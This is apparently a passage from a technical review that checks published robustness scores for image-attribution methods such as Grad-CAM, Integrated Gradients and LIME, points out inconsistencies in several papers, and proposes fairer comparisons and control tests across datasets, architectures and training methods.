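| | LIME | 0.333 | 0.553 | 0.11 | 0.065 | 0.320 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that Grad-CAM is the most stable method on every dataset and architecture, and that the order of the other methods also stays the same. They rank the datasets in the order ImageNet, CIFAR-10, COCO. They also conclude that the attribution method matters more than the architecture, that rotations and shifts disrupt attributions more than noise and brightness changes do, and that it is essential to filter out cases where the prediction changes.

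#### What the composite score rewards

The rescaled correlation makes the rankings look better preserved than they are. LIME's raw correlation on ImageNet is only 0.16, so most of the ranking is lost, but rescaling raises the value to 0.58. The paper contrasts this 0.58 with LIME's SSIM of 0.34 to argue that the method's regions move while their relative importance is mostly preserved. Two unrelated maps with a correlation of 0 get 0.5 for this component, which adds 0.17 to the composite, or half of LIME's total score on ImageNet.

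The Jaccard component measures something different for each method. The suite counts colour channels separately, so it picks the top 100 of 150,528 scores. LIME divides an image into about 100 patches of roughly 500 pixels and gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so the top 100 all come from one patch and depend on how the software breaks ties. For Grad-CAM, if the program copies one map to all three channels, the top 100 scores cover about 33 pixels. That spot is about six pixels wide, while one Grad-CAM cell on a ResNet-50 covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the overlap depends on whether the peak of the enlarged, blurry map moves by a few pixels.

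#### Retention rates

In Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's main paper, ImageNet has by far the highest retention rate. Their supplement lists the rate for every architecture and perturbation, so readers can recalculate the averages. The last two columns are new calculations from those rates, counting any listed as "below 0.1%" as zero.

| Dataset | Published retention | Rotation and noise only | All five perturbations |
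|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 27.4% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet | 63.3% | 63.3% | 25.3% |
| COCO | 28.9% | 67.0% | 27.4% |

The published ImageNet figure averages only rotation and noise, while the CIFAR-10 figure averages all five perturbations. When COCO and ImageNet are averaged over the same perturbations, COCO retains slightly more pairs, whichever set is used. The main paper's average for rotation, 30.9%, has a related error. It matches the supplement only if ImageNet is counted as zero. With the real ImageNet values, it would be 49.3%. The paper also states that the smallest of the 240 conditions contains 553 pairs, but less than 0.1% of 40,000 images is fewer than 40.

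The near-zero rates themselves are hard to believe. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The paper reports each network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network. Multiplying by AlexNet's error rates gives the ResNet-50 accuracies below. These accuracies and the network's 76.1% accuracy on clean images together set a minimum for retention, as in the earlier check on rotated images.

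| Perturbation | ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet-C | Implied minimum retention | Retention in FASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 5% | 70.1% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 29% | Below 0.1% |
| Brightness | 68% | 44% | Below 0.1% |

The two studies use different perturbation strengths, so their numbers should not match exactly, but the order is also reversed. Noise is the most harmful of the three perturbations on ImageNet-C and the least harmful in FASS, where compression and brighter images change almost every prediction. The transformer results also disagree. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), a ViT-B/16 classifies 84.1% of clean images correctly and 67.7% of ImageNet-C images on average, so at least about 52% of its predictions stay the same. In FASS, the same architecture keeps fewer than 0.1% of its predictions under three of the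 five perturbations.

Jiao and colleagues' accuracies already cast doubt on the rate for the shift, and so do other tests by Hendrycks and Dietterich, who slid images sideways one pixel at a time. From their figures, each step changes a ResNet-50's prediction about 4.8% of the time. Even if every change affected a different image, 20 steps could change at most 97% of the predictions, leaving 3% unchanged. The unchanged share is probably much higher, because the predictions for some images change repeatedly. FASS's shift is harsher because it fills the exposed strip with black, but it probably doesn't change more than 99.9% of predictions.

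Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the low rates to black borders, saturated brightness and compression artifacts. A processing error would fit the numbers better. For example, under three of the perturbations, the code may have passed pixel values from 0 to 255 to a network that expects 0 to 1. Measuring accuracy after each perturbation with the published code would show which explanation is right. Only the rotation and noise results are usable until someone does this.

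#### Which conclusions survive

In the main table, Grad-CAM's average score is 0.72 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but the supplement's rows average 0.81 on ImageNet and 0.64 on CIFAR-10. The main text also contradicts the table. It gives Grad-CAM averages on ImageNet from 0.790 for the ResNet-50 to 0.829 for the ConvNeXt, so the overall average can't be 0.72. For Integrated Gradients on the transformer, the text and the supplement have the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores the other way round.

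Restricting the supplement to rotation and noise gives these averages, which are again new calculations:

| Method | ImageNet | COCO | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Grad-CAM still has the highest score in all 24 combinations of dataset, architecture and these two perturbations, and LIME has the lowest. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP are nearly tied on CIFAR-10. Some of Grad-CAM's lead probably comes from its coarse maps, which the paper compares to a filter that absorbs small changes, but measuring how much would require chance levels for each method.

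The reported ranking of datasets is inconsistent. ImageNet ranks first for every method in the text, but three of the four methods score highest on CIFAR-10 in the main table, and CIFAR-10 is the least stable dataset according to the supplement. The rotation and noise averages agree with the supplement, but the differences between datasets may not come from the images, because the output layers also differ.

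Two of the paper's other conclusions hold only in part. On ImageNet and COCO, switching from Integrated Gradients to Grad-CAM changes the rotation and noise average by more than twice as much as switching architectures does. But on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM's own scores vary by 0.15 between architectures, more than its 0.11 lead over Integrated Gradients. The paper also describes rotation as more harmful than noise for all methods and datasets, but for Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP on CIFAR-10, noise does more damage on three of the four architectures.

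Filtering seems well justified even if the extreme rates are wrong, because rotation alone changes between 12% and 79% of predictions, depending on the dataset and architecture.

### Borrowed and untrained output layers

FASS runs CIFAR-10 images through networks that still have their 1,000 ImageNet classes. The networks have to assign one of these classes to a photograph of a deer, although none is "deer", and a blurry dog can plausibly match several of more than 100 breeds. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar argue that this does not affect the comparison, because both images in a pair go through the same output layer.

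The two maps in a pair explain the same class, but the scores are not comparable with those on ImageNet, where the explained class usually matches the object. On CIFAR-10, most of the available labels do not fit the image, so the explained class is a guess. Such guesses change easily, which may explain why only 27% of the pairs are retained after rotation and noise, compared with 63% on ImageNet. The low retention is therefore weak evidence of how a network trained on CIFAR-10 would behave.

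For COCO, they replaced each network's output layer with a new one for the 80 object categories. They did no training on COCO, so the new layer apparently kept its random starting weights. If so, its "classes" are arbitrary combinations of image features unrelated to the categories, and the maps explain those combinations.

An untrained layer can also produce high retention trivially, by assigning almost every image to the same class. Suppose the features that most photographs share give output 17 a value of 5.0 and every other output at most 4.0, and the differences between photographs change each output by at most 0.3. The layer then assigns every photograph, rotated or not, to class 17. A similar effect may explain why the ResNet-50 kept 88% of its predictions on rotated COCO images but only 59% on rotated ImageNet images.

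Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar chose not to fine-tune, and they list separating a method's stability from the model's fit as future work. Comparing datasets, however, requires training the output layer first, which takes little compute when the rest of the network is frozen. On COCO, a workable prediction rule is to explain one chosen category and require its score to stay above the detection threshold.

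### Rules for a fair comparison

- Train the output layer on each dataset's own classes, keep the architecture and training recipe the same, and report the same kind of accuracy for each dataset.
- Apply the perturbation at the same stage on both datasets, either before or after resizing, and convert L2 budgets to the image size.
- Score the maps on a common grid of patches, like the one that Jin and colleagues use. For a comparison with CIFAR-10, an 8 by 8 grid works at both native sizes, with patches of 28 by 28 pixels on ImageNet and 4 by 4 on CIFAR-10.
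- Measure the chance level separately for each combination of dataset and attribution method.
- Average over the same perturbations on every dataset. If one perturbation leaves too few pairs on CIFAR-10, leave it out of the ImageNet average as well.
- Compare the order of the methods before comparing the scores themselves. A method can be the most robust on both datasets even if the two sets of scores are on different scales.

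A small experiment can test whether resolution contributes to a gap in scores between datasets. ImageNet photographs are shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged again, and the robustness test is repeated. This removes detail but keeps the objects, classes and framing the same. The network's accuracy will also fall, so fine-tuning it on the blurred images makes the comparison cleaner.

Running the test twice on Imagenette images with an ordinary ImageNet network shows the effect of the number of classes. In the first run, the predicted class's logit must stay the highest of all 1,000. In the second, it only has to stay the highest among the ten Imagenette classes. The network and the logit maps are identical in both runs, so any difference comes from the prediction rule. Using only images that the network classifies correctly ensures that both runs explain the same class.

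### Medical images, other photographs and vision-language models

Repetto and colleagues follow several of these rules. They fine-tuned every network on each of three medical datasets, used 224 by 224 versions of all the images, and gave every attack the same budget of 2/255. Their ResNet50 has an accuracy of 91% to 95% on all three. Even so, two of their metrics rank the datasets in opposite orders for DeepLIFT maps:

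| Images | SSIM | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Skin lesions | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.39 | 0.65 |

The agreement score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps, after each map is smoothed over 3 by 3 windows and rescaled to sum to one. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Repetto and colleagues recommend the agreement score when the position of important regions matters and SSIM when individual pixels do. They report no chance levels, so choosing a score this way doesn't settle which dataset has the more stable maps. Retinal scans have large dark areas, and two unrelated maps that are both nearly empty there will have a high SSIM.

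Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, tested 11 attribution methods on 5,000 ImageNet images and ten medical datasets from the same MedMNIST collection. They measured robustness with max-sensitivity, so lower scores are better. The order of the methods on a ResNet-50 depends heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
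|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.350 | 0.575 | 0.773 |
| Blood cells | 0.658 | 0.332 | 0.637 |
| Retinal scans | 0.307 | 0.743 | 0.102 |
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 0.319 | 0.387 | 0.853 |

Kowsar and colleagues find Grad-CAM less stable than Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, the opposite of the FASS result. The conflict may come from their metric, which rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and then measures the change without dividing by the map's overall magnitude. A smooth Grad-CAM map has many more high values than a sparse gradient map, so the same relative change produces a larger distance. Grad-CAM's high ranking in FASS therefore shouldn't be extended to other metrics without testing.

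Other numbers in the benchmark should be read with caution. Occlusion gets a sensitivity of exactly zero on the ResNet-50, both on ImageNet and on several medical datasets. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero to its fixed sliding window, but Integrated Gradients is just as deterministic and gets 0.350. A score of exactly zero suggests that the maps did not depend on the image or that the code failed. The two localisation metrics are defined differently but have identical values in every ImageNet row, so localisation counts twice in the average ranks. Grad-CAM's average rank on ImageNet with the ResNet-50 is 2.67 in the main table but 4.50 in the supplement.

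One study tried to exclude poor models by requiring an AUC of at least 0.80, where the AUC is the probability that a model scores a random example of a class above a random example of another. But its ResNet-50 assigned practically all images from two datasets to a single class. This can happen with a high AUC because the AUC depends on how the examples are ranked, not on which class scores highest for each image. Accuracy within each class would be a better filter.

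The ranking of networks can also change with the attribution method. *Position* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared three chest X-ray networks, all with an AUC above 99%. InceptionV3 had the most stable maps under LayerCAM, with an overlap of 0.777. Under Grad-CAM++, its score fell by 17.3% and DenseNet201 ranked first, although both methods are related to Grad-CAM. A hospital comparing maps from two datasets or scanners would have to use the same method for both.

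Myana and colleagues check whether a ranking of methods holds on additional datasets, which avoids comparing raw scores. They repeated their ImageNet tests on Oxford-IIIT Pet, which contains cat and dog photographs, with five fine-tuned networks. Their variant of Integrated Gradients was about 38 times as stable as the next-best method on average. On FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds, they report gains in completeness and contrastivity but no stability figure in their main results. The stability result therefore extends to only one more dataset, whose photographs resemble part of ImageNet.

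Segmentation networks need a different prediction rule, since a small perturbation nearly always changes a few of their pixel labels. *Toward Faithful Segmentation* (2026), a benchmark for attribution on these networks, found a trade-off between faithfulness and stability that visual inspection does not reveal. In the benchmark, a method that combines gradients with interventions on the image improved faithfulness and stayed robust, but required more computation.

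There is less evidence on robustness to ordinary small changes for vision-language models. Kowsar and colleagues included CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM was more stable than Integrated Gradients on CLIP (0.299 against 0.339, where lower is more stable) but less stable on a standard vision transformer (0.400 against 0.256). They removed CLIP's text encoder before computing the maps and do not state which output the maps explain. CLIP has no fixed list of classes and normally scores an image by its similarity to a text such as "a photo of a dog". Changing the text changes the output being explained, so a robustness claim about CLIP has to include the exact text or describe the classifier used instead.

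FASS, the two MedMNIST studies and the tests by Jin and colleagues all use images of 224 by 224 pixels, even where the original photographs or scans are much larger, so none of them shows what happens at higher resolutions.

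## Comparing scores across architectures and training methods

Robustness scores depend on both the attribution method and the model, and testing several methods on several models shows how much each contributes. Wang and colleagues report such tests in an appendix for two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. The table shows the top-1,000 intersection after a 50-step top-k attack, averaged over budgets from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. The averages were calculated for this report from the paper's areas under the curve.

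| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Switching from the ordinary network to the adversarially trained one raises the scores of the two methods without smoothing by 0.50, about twice the largest difference between methods on the ordinary network. The smoothed methods gain less, probably because smoothing had already removed some of the same instability. The ranking also changes, with Uniform Gradient first on the ordinary network and tied for last on the other, so no fixed share of a score can be attributed to the method. Another paper reports far lower scores than those in the last column for what appears to be the same adversarially trained network.

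### Input curvature and the Hessian bound

Smoothing and training can both stabilise a gradient map by reducing input curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the model's output with respect to the input values, describes this curvature. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the new gradient is roughly the old one plus $H\delta$. Wang and colleagues use this approximation to derive the bound

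$$\|\nabla F(x+\delta) - \nabla F(x)\|_2 \lesssim |\lambda_{\max}|\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the eigenvalue of $H$ with the largest absolute value. It gives the rate of change in the most sensitive direction.

The function $F(x) = 50x_1^2 + 0.5x_2^2$ has a Hessian with eigenvalues 100 and 1. At the point (0, 2), its gradient map is (0, 2). A step of 0.01 along $x_1$ changes the first component by 100 × 0.01 = 1, which gives (1, 2) and turns the map by 27 degrees. The same step along $x_2$ gives (0, 2.01), which points in the same direction as the original map.

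If the tester scales maps to length 1, the length of the gradient also affects their stability. Suppose training shortened the gradient to (0, 1) without changing the curvature. The step along $x_1$ would then change the gradient to (1, 1), a turn of 45 degrees. A model with less curvature can therefore have less stable maps if its gradients have shrunk proportionally more.

This bound, like Wang and Kong's similar one, guarantees nothing for a ReLU network, but it helps explain why an intervention works. For SmoothGrad, Wang and colleagues prove that the smoothed gradient changes by at most $2F_{\max}/\sigma^2$ per unit of input change, where $F_{\max}$ is the largest absolute output and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts this limit to a quarter without changing the model.

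The effect of adversarial training is less clear. Within an L2 radius $\epsilon$, a perturbation can change the training loss $L$ by at most about

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla L\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2|\lambda_{\max}|$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ now belongs to the Hessian of the loss. If the example function were the loss, the two terms would be 0.02 and 0.005 for a radius of 0.01, and 0.2 and 0.5 for a radius of 0.1. Training with a small budget therefore mainly shortens the gradient, which on its own makes rescaled maps turn more. Only a larger budget puts much pressure on the curvature.

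### Seven ways to train the same networks

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette in seven ways. They measured sensitivity on 500 images as the distance between the original and attacked gradient maps, each scaled to length 1. Lower values mean more robust maps.

| Training | What changes | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
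|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | Steps 10 to 100 times larger | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | Extra loss for long input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | Extra loss on perturbed images | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Loss under the worst small change to the weights | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
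| Smooth activation, before training | Softplus or GELU replaces ReLU | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation, after training | The same swap in the finished baseline | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees between the two maps, and 0.11 to about 6 degrees. Scores vary widely around these averages. The ResNet-50 baseline has a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.54, which is too large for all its scores to lie between 0 and 1. Some must therefore exceed 1, which corresponds to an angle of more than 60 degrees.

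The explicit penalty gives the best accuracy on both networks but makes training about four times slower, because the program has to differentiate the input gradient again. Despite its name, it penalises the length of the gradient, not the curvature. The higher learning rate gives nearly the same results with no extra computation.

The learning rate can affect attribution maps because large steps steer training towards solutions where the loss is flat with respect to the weights. Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$. Each gradient step multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so training diverges if the curvature $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$. The weight can therefore settle in a minimum with a curvature of up to 400 at the baseline's learning rate of 0.005, but only up to 4 at the high rate of 0.5.

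Mehrpanah and colleagues then use earlier results to show that flatness in the weights limits the network's sensitivity to the input. The intuition is that the first layer multiplies weights by pixel values, so a change in the weights can imitate a change in the image. They assume that a ratio between the strength of the network's internal signals and their sensitivity to the input does not fall as the learning rate rises, and they checked this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. They also used maps of log-probabilities throughout, so the argument does not automatically extend to the logit maps that most attacks target.

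Anyone testing a new training method should tune the baseline's learning rate first. The explicit penalty appears to cut sensitivity by more than 80% compared with the baseline in the table, but it brings no improvement over the same network trained with a higher learning rate.

#### How far the improvement can be trusted

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the attack may have been too weak on the smoother networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured average sensitivity to random perturbations, which fell only from 0.23 to 0.15 when the ResNet-50 was trained with the higher learning rate. The worst case the attack found for that network was 0.10, but a worst case cannot be below the average within the same budget. Either the random perturbations were larger or the attack missed much more damaging ones. If the budgets were equal, the true worst case is at least 0.15, and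 the improvement is at most fourfold instead of sixfold, unless the attack also underestimated the baseline's sensitivity. The discrepancy is larger for the network with swapped activations, which scored 0.00 under attack and 0.13 under random noise, so it also looks less robust than its attack score suggests.

The same check fails for other methods on the ResNet-50 baseline. Integrated Gradients scores 0.10 under attack and 0.20 under random noise, and gradient times input scores 0.12 under attack and 0.25 under random noise. A search that works on one model or method can fail on another, so each combination of model and method needs its own comparison with noise.

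The ranking of the training methods also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the explicit penalty raised sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.57, and sharpness-aware minimisation raised it to 0.45. Adversarial training lowered it to 0.18, and the high learning rate lowered it to 0.24. The explicit penalty could raise sensitivity by shortening gradients more than it reduces curvature, though the paper does not test that explanation. Its significance tests leave out the variation between training runs.

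### Why the transformer's score does not generalise

The baseline transformer looks far more robust than the baseline ResNet, but other results from the same paper show how little this says about transformers in general:

| Dataset and attribution method | ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, gradient | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Imagenette, gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Imagenette, Guided Backpropagation | 0.03 | 0.09 |
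| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| STL10, gradient | 0.27 | 0.69 |

Multiplying the gradient by the input almost eliminates the gap, and Guided Backpropagation reverses it. The gap also reverses on STL10, a dataset of 96 by 96 images with little training data, but that comparison used a ResNet-34 and the much smaller ViT-Tiny.

Even on Imagenette, the two baselines differ in more than architecture. The ResNet was trained with a learning rate of 0.005 and reached 77% accuracy, while the transformer was trained with 0.001 and reached 67%. Raising the learning rate alone lowered the ResNet's score to 0.10, slightly below the transformer's baseline score. Mehrpanah and colleagues also used ReLU activations in most of their transformers to isolate the effect of smooth activations. A standard ViT-B/16 uses GELU. The transformer's accuracy is also far below what pre-trained transformers achieve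 on ten easily distinguished classes, so its maps come from an unusually weak model.

A better way to compare architectures would be to train several networks of each at each of a range of learning rates, then plot sensitivity against accuracy. If the transformers were more robust at every level of accuracy, on several datasets and with several attribution methods, the architecture would be a plausible cause. Pre-trained networks also differ in training data and recipe, so a tester can only say which particular network has the more stable maps. The Feature Attribution Stability Suite, for example, compares pre-trained networks, so the differences it reports between architectures may come partly from training.

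### Attention maps respond differently

A transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention layers compute weights that determine how much information each patch takes from every other patch. Attention maps display these weights as an explanation, either for one layer or averaged over all layers. Attention rollout and attention flow trace the weights from layer to layer, and another method combines them with gradients.

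Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training that stabilises gradient maps often fails to stabilise attention maps and can make them less stable. The paper's explanation involves the entropy of the attention weights, which the softmax in each attention layer makes sum to one. Entropy is high when the weights are nearly equal and low when a few patches dominate. If the most uneven weights a layer with two patches can produce are 0.6 and 0.4, the largest possible change is a swap, with an L2 distance of 0.28. If it can produce 0.95 and 0.05, a swap has a distance of 1.27. High learning rates lower the entropy, so the attention weights can change more.

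This reasoning sets an upper bound on how far the weights can move, but it doesn't show that a small change to the image can move them that far. So the evidence that the gains don't carry over is mainly experimental. The next table shows sensitivities on Imagenette. In the table, "kernel" means a version of attention whose weights don't have to sum to one.

| Attention map | Softmax, baseline | Softmax, high learning rate | Kernel, baseline | Kernel, high learning rate |
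|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the higher learning rate made rollout and flow maps much less stable, but the baseline's stability may have little value. The baseline's average entropy was 5.26, close to the maximum of 5.27, so its weights were nearly equal for all patches. A map that gives every patch the same importance is stable, but it doesn't show which patches mattered. The higher learning rate reduced the entropy to 5.03 and made the maps more distinct, so a map may have to lose some stability to explain anything.

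The paper concludes that kernel attention restores the benefit of a high learning rate. Three of the five maps improved, but from a baseline that was mostly worse than softmax. Rollout still had a sensitivity of 0.17 after improving, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary softmax baseline. The improvement also depended on using GELU in the kernel, and switching to kernel attention means giving up pre-trained weights.

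On CIFAR-10, some gains carried over with softmax. The higher learning rate lowered the sensitivity of last-layer maps from 0.91 to 0.00 and of averaged maps from 0.59 to 0.34. The reported entropies can't explain these drops, because they are all within 0.0001 of the maximum. Entropy that high means the weights are nearly equal, and such weights could hardly produce a sensitivity of 0.91, so the reported entropies probably don't describe the maps under attack.

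The sensitivities of attention maps also can't be compared with those of gradient maps. The search took 50 steps of size 0.05 for attention maps and ten steps of size 0.01 for gradient maps, so it could move 25 times as far for attention maps.

### The dispute over adversarial training

Kamath and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes attributions more robust on small datasets but not on larger ones. But Wang and colleagues found that it made them considerably more robust on ImageNet. The table combines their top-k intersections for Integrated Gradients. Each cell gives the score for ordinary training, then the score for adversarial training. The ImageNet attack result comes from Wang and the rest from Kamath.

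| Dataset | Random noise | Top-k attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.46 → 0.54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.88 | 0.38 → 0.74 |
| Flower | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.18 → 0.59 |
| ImageNet | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.35 → 0.85 |

Adversarial training improved stability in every result under attack, but its effects under random noise were mixed. The type of perturbation therefore explains the pattern at least as well as dataset size does. On MNIST, which has the smallest images, adversarial training made Integrated Gradients maps less stable under noise, as it did on ImageNet. Kamath and colleagues did not attack the adversarially trained ImageNet network, so we cannot separate the two explanations from their results.

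Their ImageNet test used random noise on about 500 images with a ResNet-50 and covered six attribution methods:

| Attribution method | Top-k, ordinary | Top-k, adversarial | LENS, ordinary | LENS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
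| LRP | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training lowers top-k intersection for four of the six attribution methods and raises it for LRP and DeepLIFT. But it improves LENS recall, the paper's preferred metric, for four of the six, so the advantage of adversarial training doesn't disappear on ImageNet.

The four falls also amount to fewer than four separate pieces of evidence. On the adversarially trained network, gradient times input and Gradient SHAP agree to within 0.0004 on all six metrics in the paper, although they differ clearly on the ordinary network. Either the two methods produce nearly the same maps on the adversarially trained network, or the code computed one of them twice.

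#### The results conflict

Both papers took their adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the same public package, with the same training budget of 8/255. Yet the top-k intersection was 0.19 for Integrated Gradients under noise and averaged 0.85 under attack. If both papers measured the same thing, this gap can't mean that adversarial training protects against attacks but not against noise, because a worst-case search should do at least as much damage as random noise of the same size.

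Averaging over several budgets doesn't explain the gap. Even if the attack had changed nothing at budgets of 2 and 4, an average of 0.85 would imply a score of at least 0.70 at a budget of 8, assuming the score doesn't rise with the budget.

There are several possible causes:

- The search may have failed. It took only 50 steps, and a smoother network may need more.
- The noise may have been larger than 8/255 on the pixel scale, for example if the program added it after normalising the image.
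- One program may have preprocessed the images incorrectly. A network that expects raw pixel values gives unreliable maps for images that are already normalised.
- The metrics may differ. The formula printed by Wang and colleagues adds up the new scores of the original top pixels instead of counting shared pixels. Taken literally, it would mean that 1,000 pixels held 85% of all importance after the attack, which seems too high for an ImageNet map, so they probably did count pixels.

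#### "Adversarial training" covers very different budgets

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.25 on the 0–255 scale, far less than one brightness step in one colour value. The top-20 intersection after a top-k attack rose from 0.28 to 0.34 for Integrated Gradients but fell from 0.17 to 0.14 for gradient times input. They report much better attribution robustness from adversarial training when they scaled pixel values to the range 0–1.

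Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 on even smaller perturbations, of at most 0.0001 after rescaling the inputs. If that limit applies to each value, it is about 0.006 of a brightness step, or about 1/1,400 of 8/255. The loss on such an image is practically the same as on the original. If the program adds the two losses, as in the paper's formula, the total is about twice the ordinary loss, which with plain gradient descent has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. That doubling may explain some of the fall in sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.21.

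#### An experiment that would decide

The first step is to resolve the conflict on ImageNet. A tester would take the ordinary ResNet-50 and the adversarially trained one, confirm that both reach their published accuracy with the chosen preprocessing, and select a few hundred images that both classify correctly. The tester would then apply random noise and a top-k attack with several restarts to each image, both at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and score all the maps with the same code.

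The finding by Wang and colleagues holds if the attack damages the attributions more than noise does on both networks and the adversarially trained network still scores higher. Repeating the comparison with cosine similarity and LENS, each with a measured chance level, as well as top-k intersection would show whether the result depends on the metric.

The claim about dataset size is harder to test because the MNIST and ImageNet experiments also differ in resolution, architecture and number of classes. One option is to train pairs of networks, one ordinarily and one adversarially, on ImageNet subsets with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, using the same architecture, image size and training budget. Training on 10% and 100% of the images in a fixed set of classes would separate the effect of the number of images from that of the number of classes. Each setting needs several training runs, since both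 existing ImageNet results rest on a single adversarially trained network.

### When one method name means two computations

Grad-CAM on a ResNet and Grad-CAM on a transformer differ in the attribution method as well as the model. Wang and colleagues left out DeepLIFT, LRP and methods based on class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, because these don't work across a broad range of architectures.

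| Method | Standard ResNet-50 | Standard ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients | One score per input value | The same formula and resolution |
| Grad-CAM | 7 by 7 grid from the last convolutional layer | 14 by 14 grid from a layer that the tester must choose |
| Guided Backpropagation | Discards negative signals at each ReLU | Has no ReLUs to act on, so it equals the gradient |
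| Attention rollout | Not available | 14 by 14 grid |

Grad-CAM needs a grid of activations, which a convolutional network provides directly. A ViT-B/16 has a list of 197 tokens. One of them, the class token, collects information for the classifier, and the other 196 correspond to patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The program has to remove the class token and arrange the rest in a 14 by 14 grid. If it removes the wrong token, every patch shifts by one position and the map no longer lines up with the image. A robustness test would not detect this error, because the two maps it compares shift in the same way.

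In a standard ViT-B/16, the classifier uses only the class token after the final block. The patch tokens there don't affect the logit, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM returns a blank map that no perturbation can change. Testers have to choose an earlier layer, such as the input to the final block, and two papers that choose different layers are testing different methods. In the certification tests by Anani and colleagues, final-layer Grad-CAM maps did well on convolutional networks and poorly on the transformer, which may partly reflect how each architecture uses its final layer.

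Guided Backpropagation can change without any warning from the software. On STL10, the transformer that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained with GELU had a sensitivity of 0.69 for both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, as expected if the two maps are identical. A paper that lists both methods for a standard transformer may be reporting the same result twice.

**Map resolution.** Mehrpanah and colleagues enlarge every map to the size of the image before comparing it, but this adds no detail. A ResNet-50 Grad-CAM map still has only 49 independent values, compared with 196 for the transformer's map, so the ResNet's map may look more stable. Averaging each 2 by 2 block of the transformer's map reduces it to 7 by 7, the same size as the ResNet's. If the difference in stability between the two networks then shrinks, resolution caused part of it.

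## Checking the evaluation itself and reporting it

A robustness test can run without an error message and still produce a wrong score. The quickest check is to run it on attribution maps whose correct score the tester already knows.

### Control maps

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) added three such maps to a comparison of nine attribution methods on 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The maps were a fixed blob in the centre of the image, random scores at every pixel, and the output of a Sobel filter, which detects edges. A fourth control keeps the attribution method but replaces the model's weights with random numbers.

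| Control | Correct result | Likely cause of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed map | Perfect robustness on every image | The program pairs maps from different images |
| New random map each time | Chance level | The program resets the random seed before each map |
| Edge detector | The same score for every model, given the same image pairs | The models' preprocessing differs |
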